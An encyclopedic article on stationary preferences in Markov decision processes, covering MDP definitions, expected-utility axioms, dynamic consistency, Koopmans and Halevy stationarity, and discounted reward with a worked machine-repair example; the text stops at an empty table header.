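# Stationary preferences in Markov decision processes

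## States, actions, transitions and the initial distribution

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent acting in a partly random world. At each step the agent observes the state of the world and picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s for problems such as machine maintenance. It is now the main model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

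The states and probabilities alone do not determine which way of acting is better. To rank ways of acting, the modeller adds an optimality criterion, a rule that compares the streams of future rewards they produce. The most familiar criterion is discounted reward, which gives later rewards less weight. Another is the long-run average reward per step. An agent's preferences are stationary if the criterion ranks the ways of continuing from a state identically, regardless of when or how the agent reached it. Whether preferences are stationary depends on the criterion and cannot be determined from the dynamics alone.

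### Origins

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied a recurrence relation that came from an equipment-replacement problem at the RAND Corporation. The recurrence has no discount factor and gives the best expected result over N steps in terms of the best expected result over N − 1 steps. If every state can follow every other with positive probability, the N-step total grows like N times a constant, whatever the starting state. The paper closes with the example of a machine that produces items one after another and has several hidden sources of failure. At each stage, the operator can keep producing, inspect the machine, or replace parts.

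Ronald Howard came to the subject while working out which customers of Sears, Roebuck should receive catalogues, as Howard (2002) recalls in a reprinted talk from the 1970s. The model had about 50 states, with transitions every season, and the best policy was expected to raise profitability by a few percent, worth several million dollars a year. To find that policy faster, Howard developed the method called policy iteration, without knowing of Bellman's ideas on it. Howard (1960) published the method in the book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, using taxicabs and a toymaker as examples because the Sears work was proprietary. *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) then set out the form that textbooks still use, with finitely many states and actions, an immediate income, a transition law and a discount factor below 1. Blackwell treated the harder undiscounted case as a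 limit of discounted ones.

### The sequential decision process

It helps to describe the world first and leave rewards for later. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the reward-free part a sequential decision process and writes it as a tuple (S, A, T, T₀):

- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions.
- T is the transition function. For each state s and action a, T(s, a) is a probability distribution over the next state, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′.
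- T₀ is the initial distribution, from which the first state s₀ comes.

The process runs forever. Tasks that end fit the same frame if the modeller adds a terminal state that repeats endlessly.

Suppose a machine has two states, Good and Worn. In Good, the owner can only run it, after which it is Good or Worn with probability 1/2 each. In Worn, the owner can run it, which always leaves it Worn, or repair it, which always makes it Good. If the machine starts out new, the initial distribution T₀ puts probability 1 on Good, while the buyer of a used machine might put probability 0.3 on Worn. Many definitions require the same actions to be available in every state. The example meets this requirement if we add a "repair" action in Good that has the same transition probabilities as running.

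The word "Markov" refers to a restriction on T. Write s_t and a_t for the state and action at time t. Then

Pr(s_{t+1} = s′ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t, a_t) = T(s′ | s_t, a_t).

Once the present state and action are known, the earlier ones give no further information about the next state. A machine that has been Worn for ten steps behaves the same as one that has just become Worn. T is also the same function at every step.

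Whether the Markov property holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. In Bellman's factory, the chance that a part fails depends on how many items the machine has produced since someone last examined that part. A state that recorded only "working" or "broken" would leave out information that helps predict the next breakdown. Bellman therefore defined the state as a list of counts, one for each source of failure, giving the number of items produced since that source was last examined.

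The states, actions, transitions and initial distribution do not determine what the agent wants. For example, two owners of the same machine can face the same transition probabilities, with the Markov property holding for both, but have different preferences. One wants as much output as possible. The other has promised an accountant to pay for at most one repair and, once that repair has happened, ranks a second one below everything else. When the machine is Worn, the second owner has to remember whether a repair has already happened to know which action to prefer.

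*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) defines the environment as states, actions, transitions and an initial distribution, then separately adds either a reward function or a function that compares state-action pairs two at a time. These comparisons can be cyclic. For example, a designer who scores a robot on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever option scores higher on at least two of them, may prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, even though the environment is an ordinary Markovian one.

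### Histories and policies

The history at time t is the sequence of states and actions up to and including the current state, y_t = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in its most general form it maps every possible history to a probability distribution over actions. Narrower classes of policy use less of the history:

- A *history-dependent* policy may use all of it. The owner might repair the machine only after it has been Worn for three steps in a row, or only if no repair has happened before.
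- A *Markov* policy uses the current state and the time. The owner might repair a Worn machine at even-numbered steps and run it at odd-numbered ones.
- A *stationary* policy uses the current state alone. The owner might toss a coin whenever the machine is Worn.
- A *stationary deterministic* policy assigns one fixed action to each state, with no coin.

Every class contains the one below it. The last is by far the smallest. With finitely many states and the same actions available in each, it has |A|^|S| members, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. It is also the easiest to use. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a history-dependent policy may require the agent to store everything that has happened. A randomized policy can be awkward to defend, for instance to doctors who would have to draw lots between treatments for patients in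 the same condition. Whether an agent loses anything by keeping to the smallest class depends on the criterion.

The term "Markov" can be confusing because it can describe the transitions, a policy, or preferences, where it is a synonym for "stationary". These properties are independent of one another. For example, the accountant-fearing owner faces Markov transitions and has preferences that are not Markov, but could still follow a Markov policy, though it might not satisfy those preferences very well.

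An initial distribution and a policy together fix how likely every history is. The probability of a history is a product along its length,

T₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | y₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | y₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …,

where π(a | y) is the probability that the policy π chooses action a after history y. A result from probability theory, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, extends these finite products to a probability distribution over complete infinite trajectories. The extension matters because most criteria concern the whole infinite future, and an expectation over infinite futures needs a distribution over them.

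The machine has exactly two stationary deterministic policies, since only Worn offers a choice. Call them the run policy, which always runs, and the repair policy, which repairs whenever the machine is Worn. Start with a Good machine. After one step both policies give the same two histories, (Good, run, Good) and (Good, run, Worn), with probability 1/2 each. They part at the second step:

- Under both policies, (Good, run, Good, run, Good) has probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and so does (Good, run, Good, run, Worn).
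- Under the run policy, the remaining 1/2 goes to (Good, run, Worn, run, Worn).
- Under the repair policy, it goes to (Good, run, Worn, repair, Good).

The same reasoning gives the chance that the machine is in Good at a given time. Under the run policy, this chance halves at every step, to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because a Worn machine never recovers. Under the repair policy, if the chance is g now, it is g/2 + (1 − g) = 1 − g/2 at the next step. Starting from 1, this gives the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16 and so on, which converges to 2/3.

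### Reward and discount factor

A Markov decision process is a sequential decision process with a reward function R and, if the criterion uses one, a discount factor γ. R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. For the machine, R(Good, run) = 10, R(Worn, run) = 4 and R(Worn, repair) = −5. The table lists every history of three actions, starting from Good, that has positive probability under at least one of the two policies.

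| States at times 0 to 3 | Actions | Rewards | Probability, run policy | Probability, repair policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, Good, Good, Good | run, run, run | 10, 10, 10 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Good, Good, Good, Worn | run, run, run | 10, 10, 10 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Good, Good, Worn, Worn | run, run, run | 10, 10, 4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Good, Good, Worn, Good | run, run, repair | 10, 10, −5 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Good, Worn, Worn, Worn | run, run, run | 10, 4, 4 | 1/2 | 0 |
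| Good, Worn, Good, Good | run, repair, run | 10, −5, 10 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Good, Worn, Good, Worn | run, repair, run | 10, −5, 10 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each policy thus produces a random stream of rewards, and ranking these streams requires a criterion. A repair costs 5 now and makes the machine Good, which yields a reward of 10 at the next step and perhaps for some steps after. Whether this is better than a steady reward of 4 depends on how the criterion weighs near rewards against distant ones.

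Discounting is one way to weight rewards by when they arrive. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. A policy's value function gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state.

Authors define MDPs slightly differently. Grand-Clément lets the reward depend on the next state too, as r(s, a, s′). Averaging over the next state gives a reward R(s, a) with the same expectation but not the same spread, so this simplification is safe only for criteria that depend on expectations alone. Pitis includes γ in the definition of an MDP, while Colaço Carr and colleagues, who work with averages, leave it out.

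Many textbooks also omit the initial distribution, T₀. According to Dolgov and Durfee (2006), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, this is because in an ordinary discounted MDP there is a policy that is optimal for every initial distribution. T₀ matters if the agent must also keep some expected cost under a limit, because then there is generally no such policy. Even without constraints, a policy that is optimal for one T₀ can choose poor actions in states that the agent never reaches from there.

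### Lotteries and expected utility

A preference between two ways of continuing concerns the whole uncertain future, not just the reward at a single step. The standard tool for analyzing such preferences is the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from a set of outcomes and a ranking of lotteries over them, without assuming numerical utilities.

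A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. T(Good, run) is a lottery whose outcomes are the next states. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes and two lotteries, p = (0.7, 0.3, 0) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Mixing them means playing p with probability α and q otherwise. For α = 0.6, the result is the lottery 0.6p + 0.4q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

Write p ≻ q when the agent strictly prefers p to q. Pitis states the theorem with four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries p, q and r:

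- *Asymmetry.* If p ≻ q, then not q ≻ p.
- *Negative transitivity.* If neither p ≻ q nor q ≻ r, then not p ≻ r.
- *Independence.* If p ≻ q and 0 < α ≤ 1, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r.
- *Continuity.* If p ≻ q ≻ r, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

Independence requires that a component shared by two lotteries not affect how they are ranked. It is the most disputed of the four axioms, and people's choices can violate it, most famously in the Allais paradox. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even a tiny probability of them would outweigh everything else.

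The ranking satisfies the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

p ≻ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) > Σ q(x)u(x),

where the sums run over the outcomes x. With utilities 10, 5 and 0 in Li's example, p has expected utility 8.5, q has 3.5, and the mixture has 6.5, which is 0.6 · 8.5 + 0.4 · 3.5.

With finitely many outcomes, we can construct u by assigning utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome x in between, u(x) is the unique probability α at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability α and the worst otherwise. For example, if a traveller likes Paris best and a remote village least, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Rome and a 70% chance of Paris with a 30% chance of the village, then Rome has a utility of 0.7. By independence, the agent can replace every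 outcome in a lottery with its equivalent mixture of best and worst. This reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, equal to the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers a higher chance.

Li formalized the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, but used a continuity axiom that also applies when q is exactly as good as p. By independence, p is better than any mixture of p with something worse, so no such mixture can be better than q when q is as good as p. Therefore, only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy Li's axioms. The strict form above avoids this problem.

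The utility function is not quite unique. If u represents a ranking, then v represents the same ranking if and only if v = c + d·u for some constant c and some positive constant d. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. One direction is immediate, since such a change moves all expected utilities in step. For the other, take two outcomes b and w with b ≻ w, and an outcome x ranked between them. The indifference probability α for x is a fact about the ranking, so both functions must agree on it:

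(u(x) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)) = α = (v(x) − v(w)) / (v(b) − v(w)).

Solving for v(x) gives v(x) = c + d·u(x), where d = (v(b) − v(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)) is positive. If x lies above b or below w, the same argument works with b or w as the middle outcome. Li's Lean proof of this half starts from two functions that represent the same ranking, so the problem with the continuity axiom does not affect it.

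The traveller's utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 could therefore just as well be 5, 3.8 and 1. They could not be replaced by their squares, 1, 0.49 and 0, even though squaring keeps the three places in order. With the original numbers, the traveller prefers Rome to a 60% chance of Paris and a 40% chance of the village. With the squared numbers, the preference flips. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) calls such a function cardinal because the differences between utilities matter, not only their order. Similarly, multiplying all the rewards in a discounted MDP by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Adding a constant has no effect because every policy receives it at every step.

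In a sequential decision process, an outcome can be an entire future, consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. The theorem assigns a utility to every such future but does not break that utility down into rewards at separate steps. Pitis derives the breakdown from the uniqueness of the utilities. If an agent ranks the possible continuations the same way just before and just after committing to an action, the utilities at the two moments can differ only by an added constant c and a positive factor d. Here c serves as a reward and d as a discount factor.

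## What it means for preferences to depend only on the current state

To define stationary preferences precisely, we need to specify what the agent ranks. In Pitis, the agent ranks *prospects*. A prospect is a pair (s, Π) that represents the random future produced when the agent starts in state s and follows policy Π. Π can be any policy, including one whose actions depend on everything that has happened since s. For the machine owner, (Worn, run policy) and (Worn, repair policy) are different prospects.

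Pitis's *Markov preference* assumption is that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or on the history. Write Π ≻_y Ω when the agent, after history y, prefers continuing with Π to continuing with Ω. Preferences are stationary if, for any two histories y and y′ that end in the same state,

Π ≻_y Ω exactly when Π ≻_{y′} Ω.

The two histories can differ in length, so the condition covers the time as well as the events.

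Stationarity restricts only how an agent ranks its options. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, starts from a broader ranking of pairs, each made up of a history and a plan for continuing. Such a ranking can place the same plan higher after an elating history than after a traumatic one. Stationary preferences allow one past to leave the agent worse off than another, as long as the agent would choose the same way after both.

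### Prospects, trajectories and policies

Pitis avoids ranking trajectories, or ranking policies without a starting state, because such rankings can violate asymmetry, meaning that the agent may prefer p to q and also q to p.

A trajectory omits the risks that did not materialise. In the machine example, the trajectory in which the machine stays Good for three steps is equally likely under the run policy and the repair policy. It shows three rewards of 10 but not what the owner would have done with a Worn machine. Similarly, one driver might run a red light and arrive in ten minutes while another stops and arrives in twelve. The first trip had the better outcome, but the second is better when judged by what could have happened. Someone who ranks bare trajectories has to choose whether to judge them by what happened or by what could have happened, and the latter requires guessing how the agent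 would have behaved in situations it never reached.

Ranking *lotteries* over trajectories avoids much of this problem, since a lottery includes the unrealised risks. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) takes this approach. However, many such lotteries correspond to no policy. No owner can choose a machine that stays Good forever with certainty, so a preference for that lottery over another is hypothetical. Preferences over prospects are also partly hypothetical. Within the process, an agent only chooses between prospects that begin in the same state, but Pitis needs to compare prospects across states to apply the expected utility theorem. Pitis therefore imagines a designer who chooses from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which state the agent will occupy.

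A bare policy has a different defect, which is that its rank depends on where the agent is likely to be. Suppose there are two states, A and B, with no path between them. Policy 1 is worth 10 from A and 0 from B, while policy 2 is worth 4 from A and 8 from B. If the agent starts in A with probability p, then

- policy 1 is worth 10p,
- policy 2 is worth 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p.

Policy 1 is better only if 14p > 8, or p > 4/7. At p = 0.7, policy 1 has an expected value of 7 and policy 2 has an expected value of 5.2. If the agent then observes that it is in B, policy 2 is better, with a value of 8 against 0. The observation reverses the agent's preference between the policies without changing its tastes.

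The conflict disappears once the comparison specifies the starting state, because policy 1 is better from A and policy 2 is better from B, whatever p is. An agent that can observe the state before it acts does not need the threshold of 4/7. It can follow policy 1 from A and policy 2 from B, which is worth 10p + 8(1 − p), at least as much as either policy alone for every p. The threshold matters only to an agent that must commit to one of the two policies without knowing the state.

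### Reasons for the assumption

Pitis gives four justifications for Markov preference:

- *Time 0.* We can restrict the inquiry to the start of the process, when there is no earlier history for preferences to depend on.
- *The criterion.* The assumption follows from certain preference structures, including the one that goes with the standard optimality criteria for MDPs.
- *Agent design.* Many agents cannot take the past into account anyway. Pitis's example is DQN, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games and chose its moves from the last few frames on the screen.
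- *Construction.* A modeller can build a larger state that includes whatever the preferences depend on.

Considering preferences only at time 0 leaves out every case in which they could depend on more than the current state. Designing an agent to observe only the current state limits its memory, but its designer's preferences may still depend on the past. For example, a program that observes only "Worn" cannot serve an owner who will pay for one repair but not two, because that observation doesn't show whether a repair has already been made. Enlarging the state may well be right, but it replaces the original model and so doesn't answer the question about preferences in that model.

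The justification from the criterion is more substantial. Pitis shows that ranking prospects by the value function of an MDP satisfies seven axioms of rational planning, although those axioms also allow a discount factor that varies with the state and action. The result covers a fixed discount factor below 1 and undiscounted tasks that end. But V^Π(s), the value of policy Π from state s, takes only a state and a policy as inputs, so a ranking by V could not depend on the past even if the agent's original objective did. We still have to check that, after a given history, V ranks the remaining options as the original objective would.

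### Markov transitions, stationary policies and stationary preferences

The words "Markov" and "stationary" have several other meanings close to this one. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, called an axiom about consumption over time "stationarity", in a setting with no states. The table lists the properties that are easiest to confuse.

| Property | What it describes | What it requires |
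|---|---|---|
| Markov transitions | The world | The current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state |
| Stationary policy | Behaviour | The action depends on the current state alone |
| Stationary preferences | Rankings after different histories | Histories that end in the same state lead to the same ranking of continuations |
| Dynamic consistency | Rankings at successive times | The agent ranks tomorrow's plans today as it will rank them tomorrow |
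| Koopmans's stationarity | A ranking at a single time | Dropping a common first outcome and moving the rest one step earlier leaves the order unchanged |

A small example from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh shows that Markov transitions do not guarantee stationary preferences. An agent starts at s₀, passes through either s₁ or ŝ₁ to reach s₂, and then goes to either s₃ or ŝ₃. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow the agent to prefer ending in s₃ if it came through s₁ and ŝ₃ if it came through ŝ₁. At s₂, this agent has to remember its route to choose, even though the route has no effect on what can happen next.

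Stationary preferences also do not require a stationary policy. An owner who is indifferent between running and repairing a Worn machine can alternate between the two without violating those preferences.

It would also be a mistake to think that only sums of discounted rewards can ignore the past. Haskell lists several other models in which preferences are independent of history:

- *Epstein–Zin preferences* separate the agent's attitude to risk from its willingness to shift consumption between periods.
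- *Smooth ambiguity preferences* with a fixed prior express caution about which of several transition models is correct.
- *Nested Markov risk measures* evaluate each step under the worst transition probabilities in a given set.

In each model, the value of a plan combines current consumption with a single number that summarises the possible values at the next step. Neither operation depends on earlier events. But Haskell's processes end at a fixed date, so the ranking can still change as that date approaches. Independence of history is weaker than stationarity, which also rules out dependence on time.

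### Dynamic consistency

A dynamically consistent agent does not plan to do something tomorrow that it will then prefer not to do. Pitis states the condition as follows. Let aΠ be the policy of taking action a now and following Π afterwards. Then

(s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) exactly when (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω),

where (T(s, a), Π) is the lottery over prospects in which the next state comes from T(s, a) and the agent follows Π from it. The agent must therefore rank the continuations identically just before and just after it commits to a.

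The condition does not apply once the agent learns the next state. Suppose an action leads to A with probability 0.7 and to B with probability 0.3, with the values given earlier. Before acting, the agent prefers to follow policy 1 after the action, and it still does after acting but before observing the next state. If it then observes that it is in B, it prefers policy 2. This change does not violate the axiom because it is a response to new information.

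Haskell's version of dynamic consistency does refer to the next state. If two plans begin with the same current consumption and one is at least as good as the other after every possible next state, it must be at least as good now. This axiom does not determine how policies 1 and 2 compare, since each is better in one state, but under it the agent must rank the combined plan, policy 1 in A and policy 2 in B, at least as high as either. Pitis's condition has the same consequence for an agent that maximises expected utility, because a plan that is at least as good in each possible next state also has at least as high an expected value.

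An agent can be dynamically consistent without having stationary preferences. For example, the owner who promised an accountant to pay for at most one repair objects to a second repair as much before the first one as after it, so the owner's earlier and later preferences never conflict. But the owner's ranking in Worn depends on whether a repair has already happened.

### Koopmans's axiom

Koopmans studied preferences over infinite consumption programs, with no uncertainty and no actions, and showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience for at least some classes of programs. Stationarity was one of the postulates. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state it compactly. If αx denotes the program that starts with consumption α and continues with the program x, one period later, then

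αx ≿ αy exactly when x ≿ y,

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". Discounted utility satisfies the axiom because placing α in front adds u(α) to both sides and multiplies the rest of both by the same discount factor. Bleichrodt and colleagues also prove a converse. A ranking has a discounted utility representation if and only if it satisfies stationarity, some continuity and regularity conditions, and one further substantive axiom, which is that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on later consumption. Their version repairs gaps in the original, which never specified the programs it covered and had the unintended implication that utility is bounded.

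Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, applies the axiom to the streams of expected rewards that policies generate in an MDP without discounting. The paper also uses "stationary" in the usual sense, for policies whose action depends on the state but not on the time. The axiom restricts how the agent compares streams, whereas the stationarity of a policy restricts how the agent behaves.

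Koopmans's axiom involves only one point in time. Both x ≿ y and αx ≿ αy are judgments the agent makes today. Stationary preferences, by contrast, relate judgments the agent makes on different days. Dynamic consistency connects them. Suppose that today's choice concerns only what follows a fixed first outcome α, and that the situation tomorrow is otherwise the same as today's:

1. By dynamic consistency, the agent prefers αx to αy today exactly when it will prefer x to y tomorrow.
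2. By stationary preferences, it will prefer x to y tomorrow exactly when it prefers x to y today.
3. Together, these give Koopmans's axiom.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proves a more symmetrical result for preferences over single payments at given dates. Consider someone who answers three questions about payments a week apart:

- Today, how much next week is exactly as good as $100 now? Call the answer x.
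- Today, how much in week 5 is exactly as good as $100 in week 4? Call it y.
- In week 4, how much in week 5 is exactly as good as $100 now? Call it z.

Halevy's three properties each equate two of the answers. *Stationarity* means that delaying both payments equally does not change how the person ranks them on a given date, so x = y. *Time invariance* means that the person has the same preferences on every date when delays are measured from that date, so x = z. *Time consistency* means that the person ranks payments on fixed calendar dates the same way whenever someone asks, so y = z. Any two of these equations imply the third by substitution. Halevy's general proof uses the same substitution for arbitrary payments and delays.

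Halevy's terms can confuse readers used to MDPs. Stationary preferences in a decision process correspond most closely to what he calls time invariance, because both involve comparing rankings made at different times. His stationarity is the single-payment counterpart of Koopmans's axiom, and his time consistency is the counterpart of dynamic consistency.

Halevy also put the three questions to first-year students at the University of British Columbia, offering delayed payments of $99 to $110 against $100, as well as smaller stakes of around $10. The analysis covered 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in a follow-up. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent students had stationary preferences in Halevy's sense. In practice, too, people can therefore have one property without the other. One explanation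 Halevy offers is that people do not fully foresee when they will be short of cash. A decision process that models such a student would include cash on hand in the state, so the change in answers between weeks would not necessarily count against stationary preferences.

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Schwarz objects that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine but not wine every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but you know you will have some in nine days. You can reasonably prefer wine to no wine today but no wine to wine in ten days. When day 10 comes, you will still prefer no wine, so you are time consistent. You are not stationary, so by Halevy's result you cannot be time invariant either. But your underlying taste for occasional wine has not changed. It only appears to change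 because "wine today" doesn't specify what came before it.

Schwarz concludes that Halevy assumes preferences about one date are separable from what happens on other dates, although Halevy says that the paper imposes no such restriction. Halevy's proof is valid without this assumption. The assumption comes in when someone applies the result to choices made against a varied background, because the same payment on the same date is then no longer the same option. In a decision process, whether the background matters depends on what the state includes. If the state includes whether you had wine yesterday, day 0 and day 10 are different states, and stationary preferences do not require the same choice in both.

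Groups provide a case where an agent can be time invariant or time consistent, but not both. Suppose two people have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and their group weights a reward t steps away by the average, (0.9^t + 0.5^t)/2. The group has to choose between a reward of 10 at step 10 and a reward of 12 at step 11. At time 0, these are worth about 1.75 and 1.89, so the group prefers to wait. Once step 10 arrives, there are two ways to proceed:

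- The group can apply its formula afresh. The immediate reward is now worth 10 and the later one 12 · 0.7 = 8.4, so it takes the 10. It uses the same rule at every step but abandons its plan.
- The group can keep the weights it gave to each calendar date at the outset. It still prefers to wait, but its preference between a reward now and a reward one step later depends on the date.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that research on collective choice had confused stationarity, time consistency and time invariance. A group's preferences cannot be stationary unless they copy one member's, but they can be time consistent if the group gives up time invariance.

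### Restarted and conditional evaluation

The group's two options are instances of a general choice. Suppose an agent has an optimality criterion at time 0 and has since gone through a history y that ends in state s. It can rank its remaining options in either of two ways:

- *Restarted evaluation* applies the criterion afresh, as if the process began at s.
- *Conditional evaluation* keeps the objective that was fixed at time 0, including whatever y has already contributed to it, and conditions on the fact that y happened.

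Restarted evaluation always gives stationary preferences, because the agent discards y before comparing prospects. This holds for any criterion that ranks prospects, however much the original objective depends on the past, so we can infer nothing about that objective from it. To learn about the objective, we need to check whether conditional evaluation gives the same ranking.

Money provides a simple illustration. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* considers two payments, r₁ and r₂, and an agent whose utility depends on their total. After the agent has received r₁, the 2023 work defines the conditional utility of the second payment as

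U(r₂ | r₁) = u(r₁ + r₂) − u(r₁).

If u is linear, this equals u(r₂), and the first payment drops out. If u(x) = ln(1 + x), the first payment remains and can change the agent's choice. Suppose the second stage is a choice between $400 for certain and an 80% chance of $1,000. Restarted evaluation gives the sure payment a utility of 5.99 and the gamble an expected utility of 5.53, so the agent takes the $400. But if the agent already has $400 from the first stage, the conditional utilities are 0.69 for the sure payment and 1.00 for the gamble, so it takes the gamble. Its choice depends on money it has already received, which a state describing only the current bet would omit.

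The two methods must produce the same ranking, but the numbers can differ. For example, with u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the conditional utility of r₂ is e^(−r₁) · u(r₂). An earlier payment shrinks all the later utilities by the same positive factor, so their order doesn't change. The history can also add the same amount, whatever its size, to every option's utility without affecting the choice.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh turn the agreement into an axiom, which they call *memorylessness*. Let τ be a past trajectory that ends in state s, let L and M be lotteries over trajectories that start from s, and let τ · L be the lottery that results from placing τ before every trajectory in L. The axiom states that

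τ · L ≿ τ · M exactly when L ≿ M.

The left side is the conditional ranking and the right side is the restarted one. In their example, an agent that prefers ŝ₃ to s₃ when it starts at s₂ must also prefer ŝ₃ when it arrives at s₂ from earlier states, whether it came through s₁ or ŝ₁. The axiom does not determine which route to s₂ is better overall.

An agent that maximises the expected utility of the whole trajectory is dynamically consistent if it evaluates plans conditional on its history. Its overall expected utility is the sum, over the possible histories y at a given time, of the probability of y times the expected utility given y. Changing the plan after one history affects only that history's term, so a change that looks better after y also looked better at the start, provided y had positive probability. The agent therefore never has reason to abandon its original plan, though it may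 need to remember the past to follow it. If it instead evaluates plans as though it were starting afresh from the current state, it no longer needs that memory but may depart from the plan that was best by its original objective. It can safely ignore the past only if the two rankings agree.

With additive rewards, authors usually call a decision problem stationary if the transitions and rewards are the same at every step. In *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II*, Kreps (1977) considered agents that maximise the expected utility of the reward stream, whether or not that utility is a sum. For these agents, he also required the preference structure itself to be stationary. He used this requirement to study when stationary strategies are optimal and to simplify the computation of good ones. Ordinary average reward satisfies Koopmans's axiom, since adding the same reward to the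 front of two streams changes neither long-run average, but Kreps showed by example that his definition of stationarity is inadequate for generalisations of average reward.

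## Discounted reward

At time 0, an agent with the discounted criterion ranks policies by the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + ….

After a history y = (s₀, a₀, …, s_t) that ends in state s, conditional evaluation ranks the policies Π available from s by the expected value of the whole sum, given y.

### The value of continuing after a history

The sum splits at time t. The history fixes every reward before t, and every reward from t onwards carries a factor of at least γ^t, which we can take outside the expectation. What remains inside is the expected value of R(s_t, a_t) + γR(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + …. Since the transitions are Markov, this is the same as for a process that begins in s and follows Π, so it equals V^Π(s). The conditional value of Π after y is therefore

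C(y) + γ^t V^Π(s),

where C(y) = R(s₀, a₀) + … + γ^{t−1}R(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) is the discounted reward already received. If the agent compares Π with another policy Ω, the difference is

γ^t (V^Π(s) − V^Ω(s)).

C(y) cancels, and γ^t is positive whenever γ is. The sign therefore depends only on s, so conditional and restarted evaluation give the same ranking, which means discounted preferences are stationary.

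A policy chosen at time 0 may make the agent's actions from s depend on events before it reached s. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* therefore defines an "offset" policy, which acts from s as the original policy would after those events. Every policy is the offset of some other policy, so the agent has the same options from s after every history. The best future value it can obtain therefore also depends only on s.

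Grand-Clément notes that the models of the 1950s treated 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops after any given step and gives no further reward. The agent then collects the reward at time t with probability γ^t, so the discounted sum is its expected total reward. At γ = 0.9, a new process lasts ten steps on average, and a process that has already run for a hundred steps also lasts ten more on average. An agent that is still running therefore has no reason to plan differently, which explains more concretely why γ^t drops out.

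### What each assumption does

The derivation uses four assumptions, and each blocks a different way for the past or the time to affect the ranking.

- *Rewards depend on the current state and action.* If the machine owner paid 5 for the first repair and 50 for every later one, the repair policy would have one value in Worn before the first repair and another after it.
- *Transitions are Markov.* If a machine wore out faster after each repair, the rewards would be the same but their probabilities would depend on the history.
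- *The agent maximises an expectation of the sum.* This is what lets C(y) separate from the future as a constant. For the agent with logarithmic utility, who took the gamble only after receiving $400, the earlier payment stayed inside the utility function.
- *γ is a positive constant.* Suppose the rewards had arbitrary weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … instead. At time t the next rewards have weights w_t, w_{t+1}, …, and these are proportional to the original ones at every t only if w_t = w₀γ^t. A mixture of two discount factors does not have this form.

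The fourth assumption is stronger than necessary. If the discount factor varied with the state and action, the values of all continuations of a given history would be multiplied by the same product of past factors, so their order would not change.

The argument fails at γ = 0. Only the first reward counts, so an owner who starts with a Worn machine prefers running it, for a reward of 4, to repairing it, for −5. From time 1 onwards, every policy has the same conditional value, C(y), so the owner is indifferent between them. If the owner restarted the evaluation, they would still prefer running a Worn machine. The owner's preferences therefore depend on the time if they keep their original objective.

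### Values in the machine example

To compute V^π for a stationary deterministic policy π, we can use the fact that the value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of the next state:

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. This is the Bellman equation for π. There is one such equation for each state, and together they determine the values.

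Let G and W be the values of the machine's Good and Worn states. Under both policies, G = 10 + γ(G + W)/2. Under the repair policy, W = −5 + γG. Under the run policy, W = 4 + γW, so W = 4/(1 − γ). Solving these equations gives the following values.

| Discount factor | Good, run policy | Good, repair policy | Worn, run policy | Worn, repair policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
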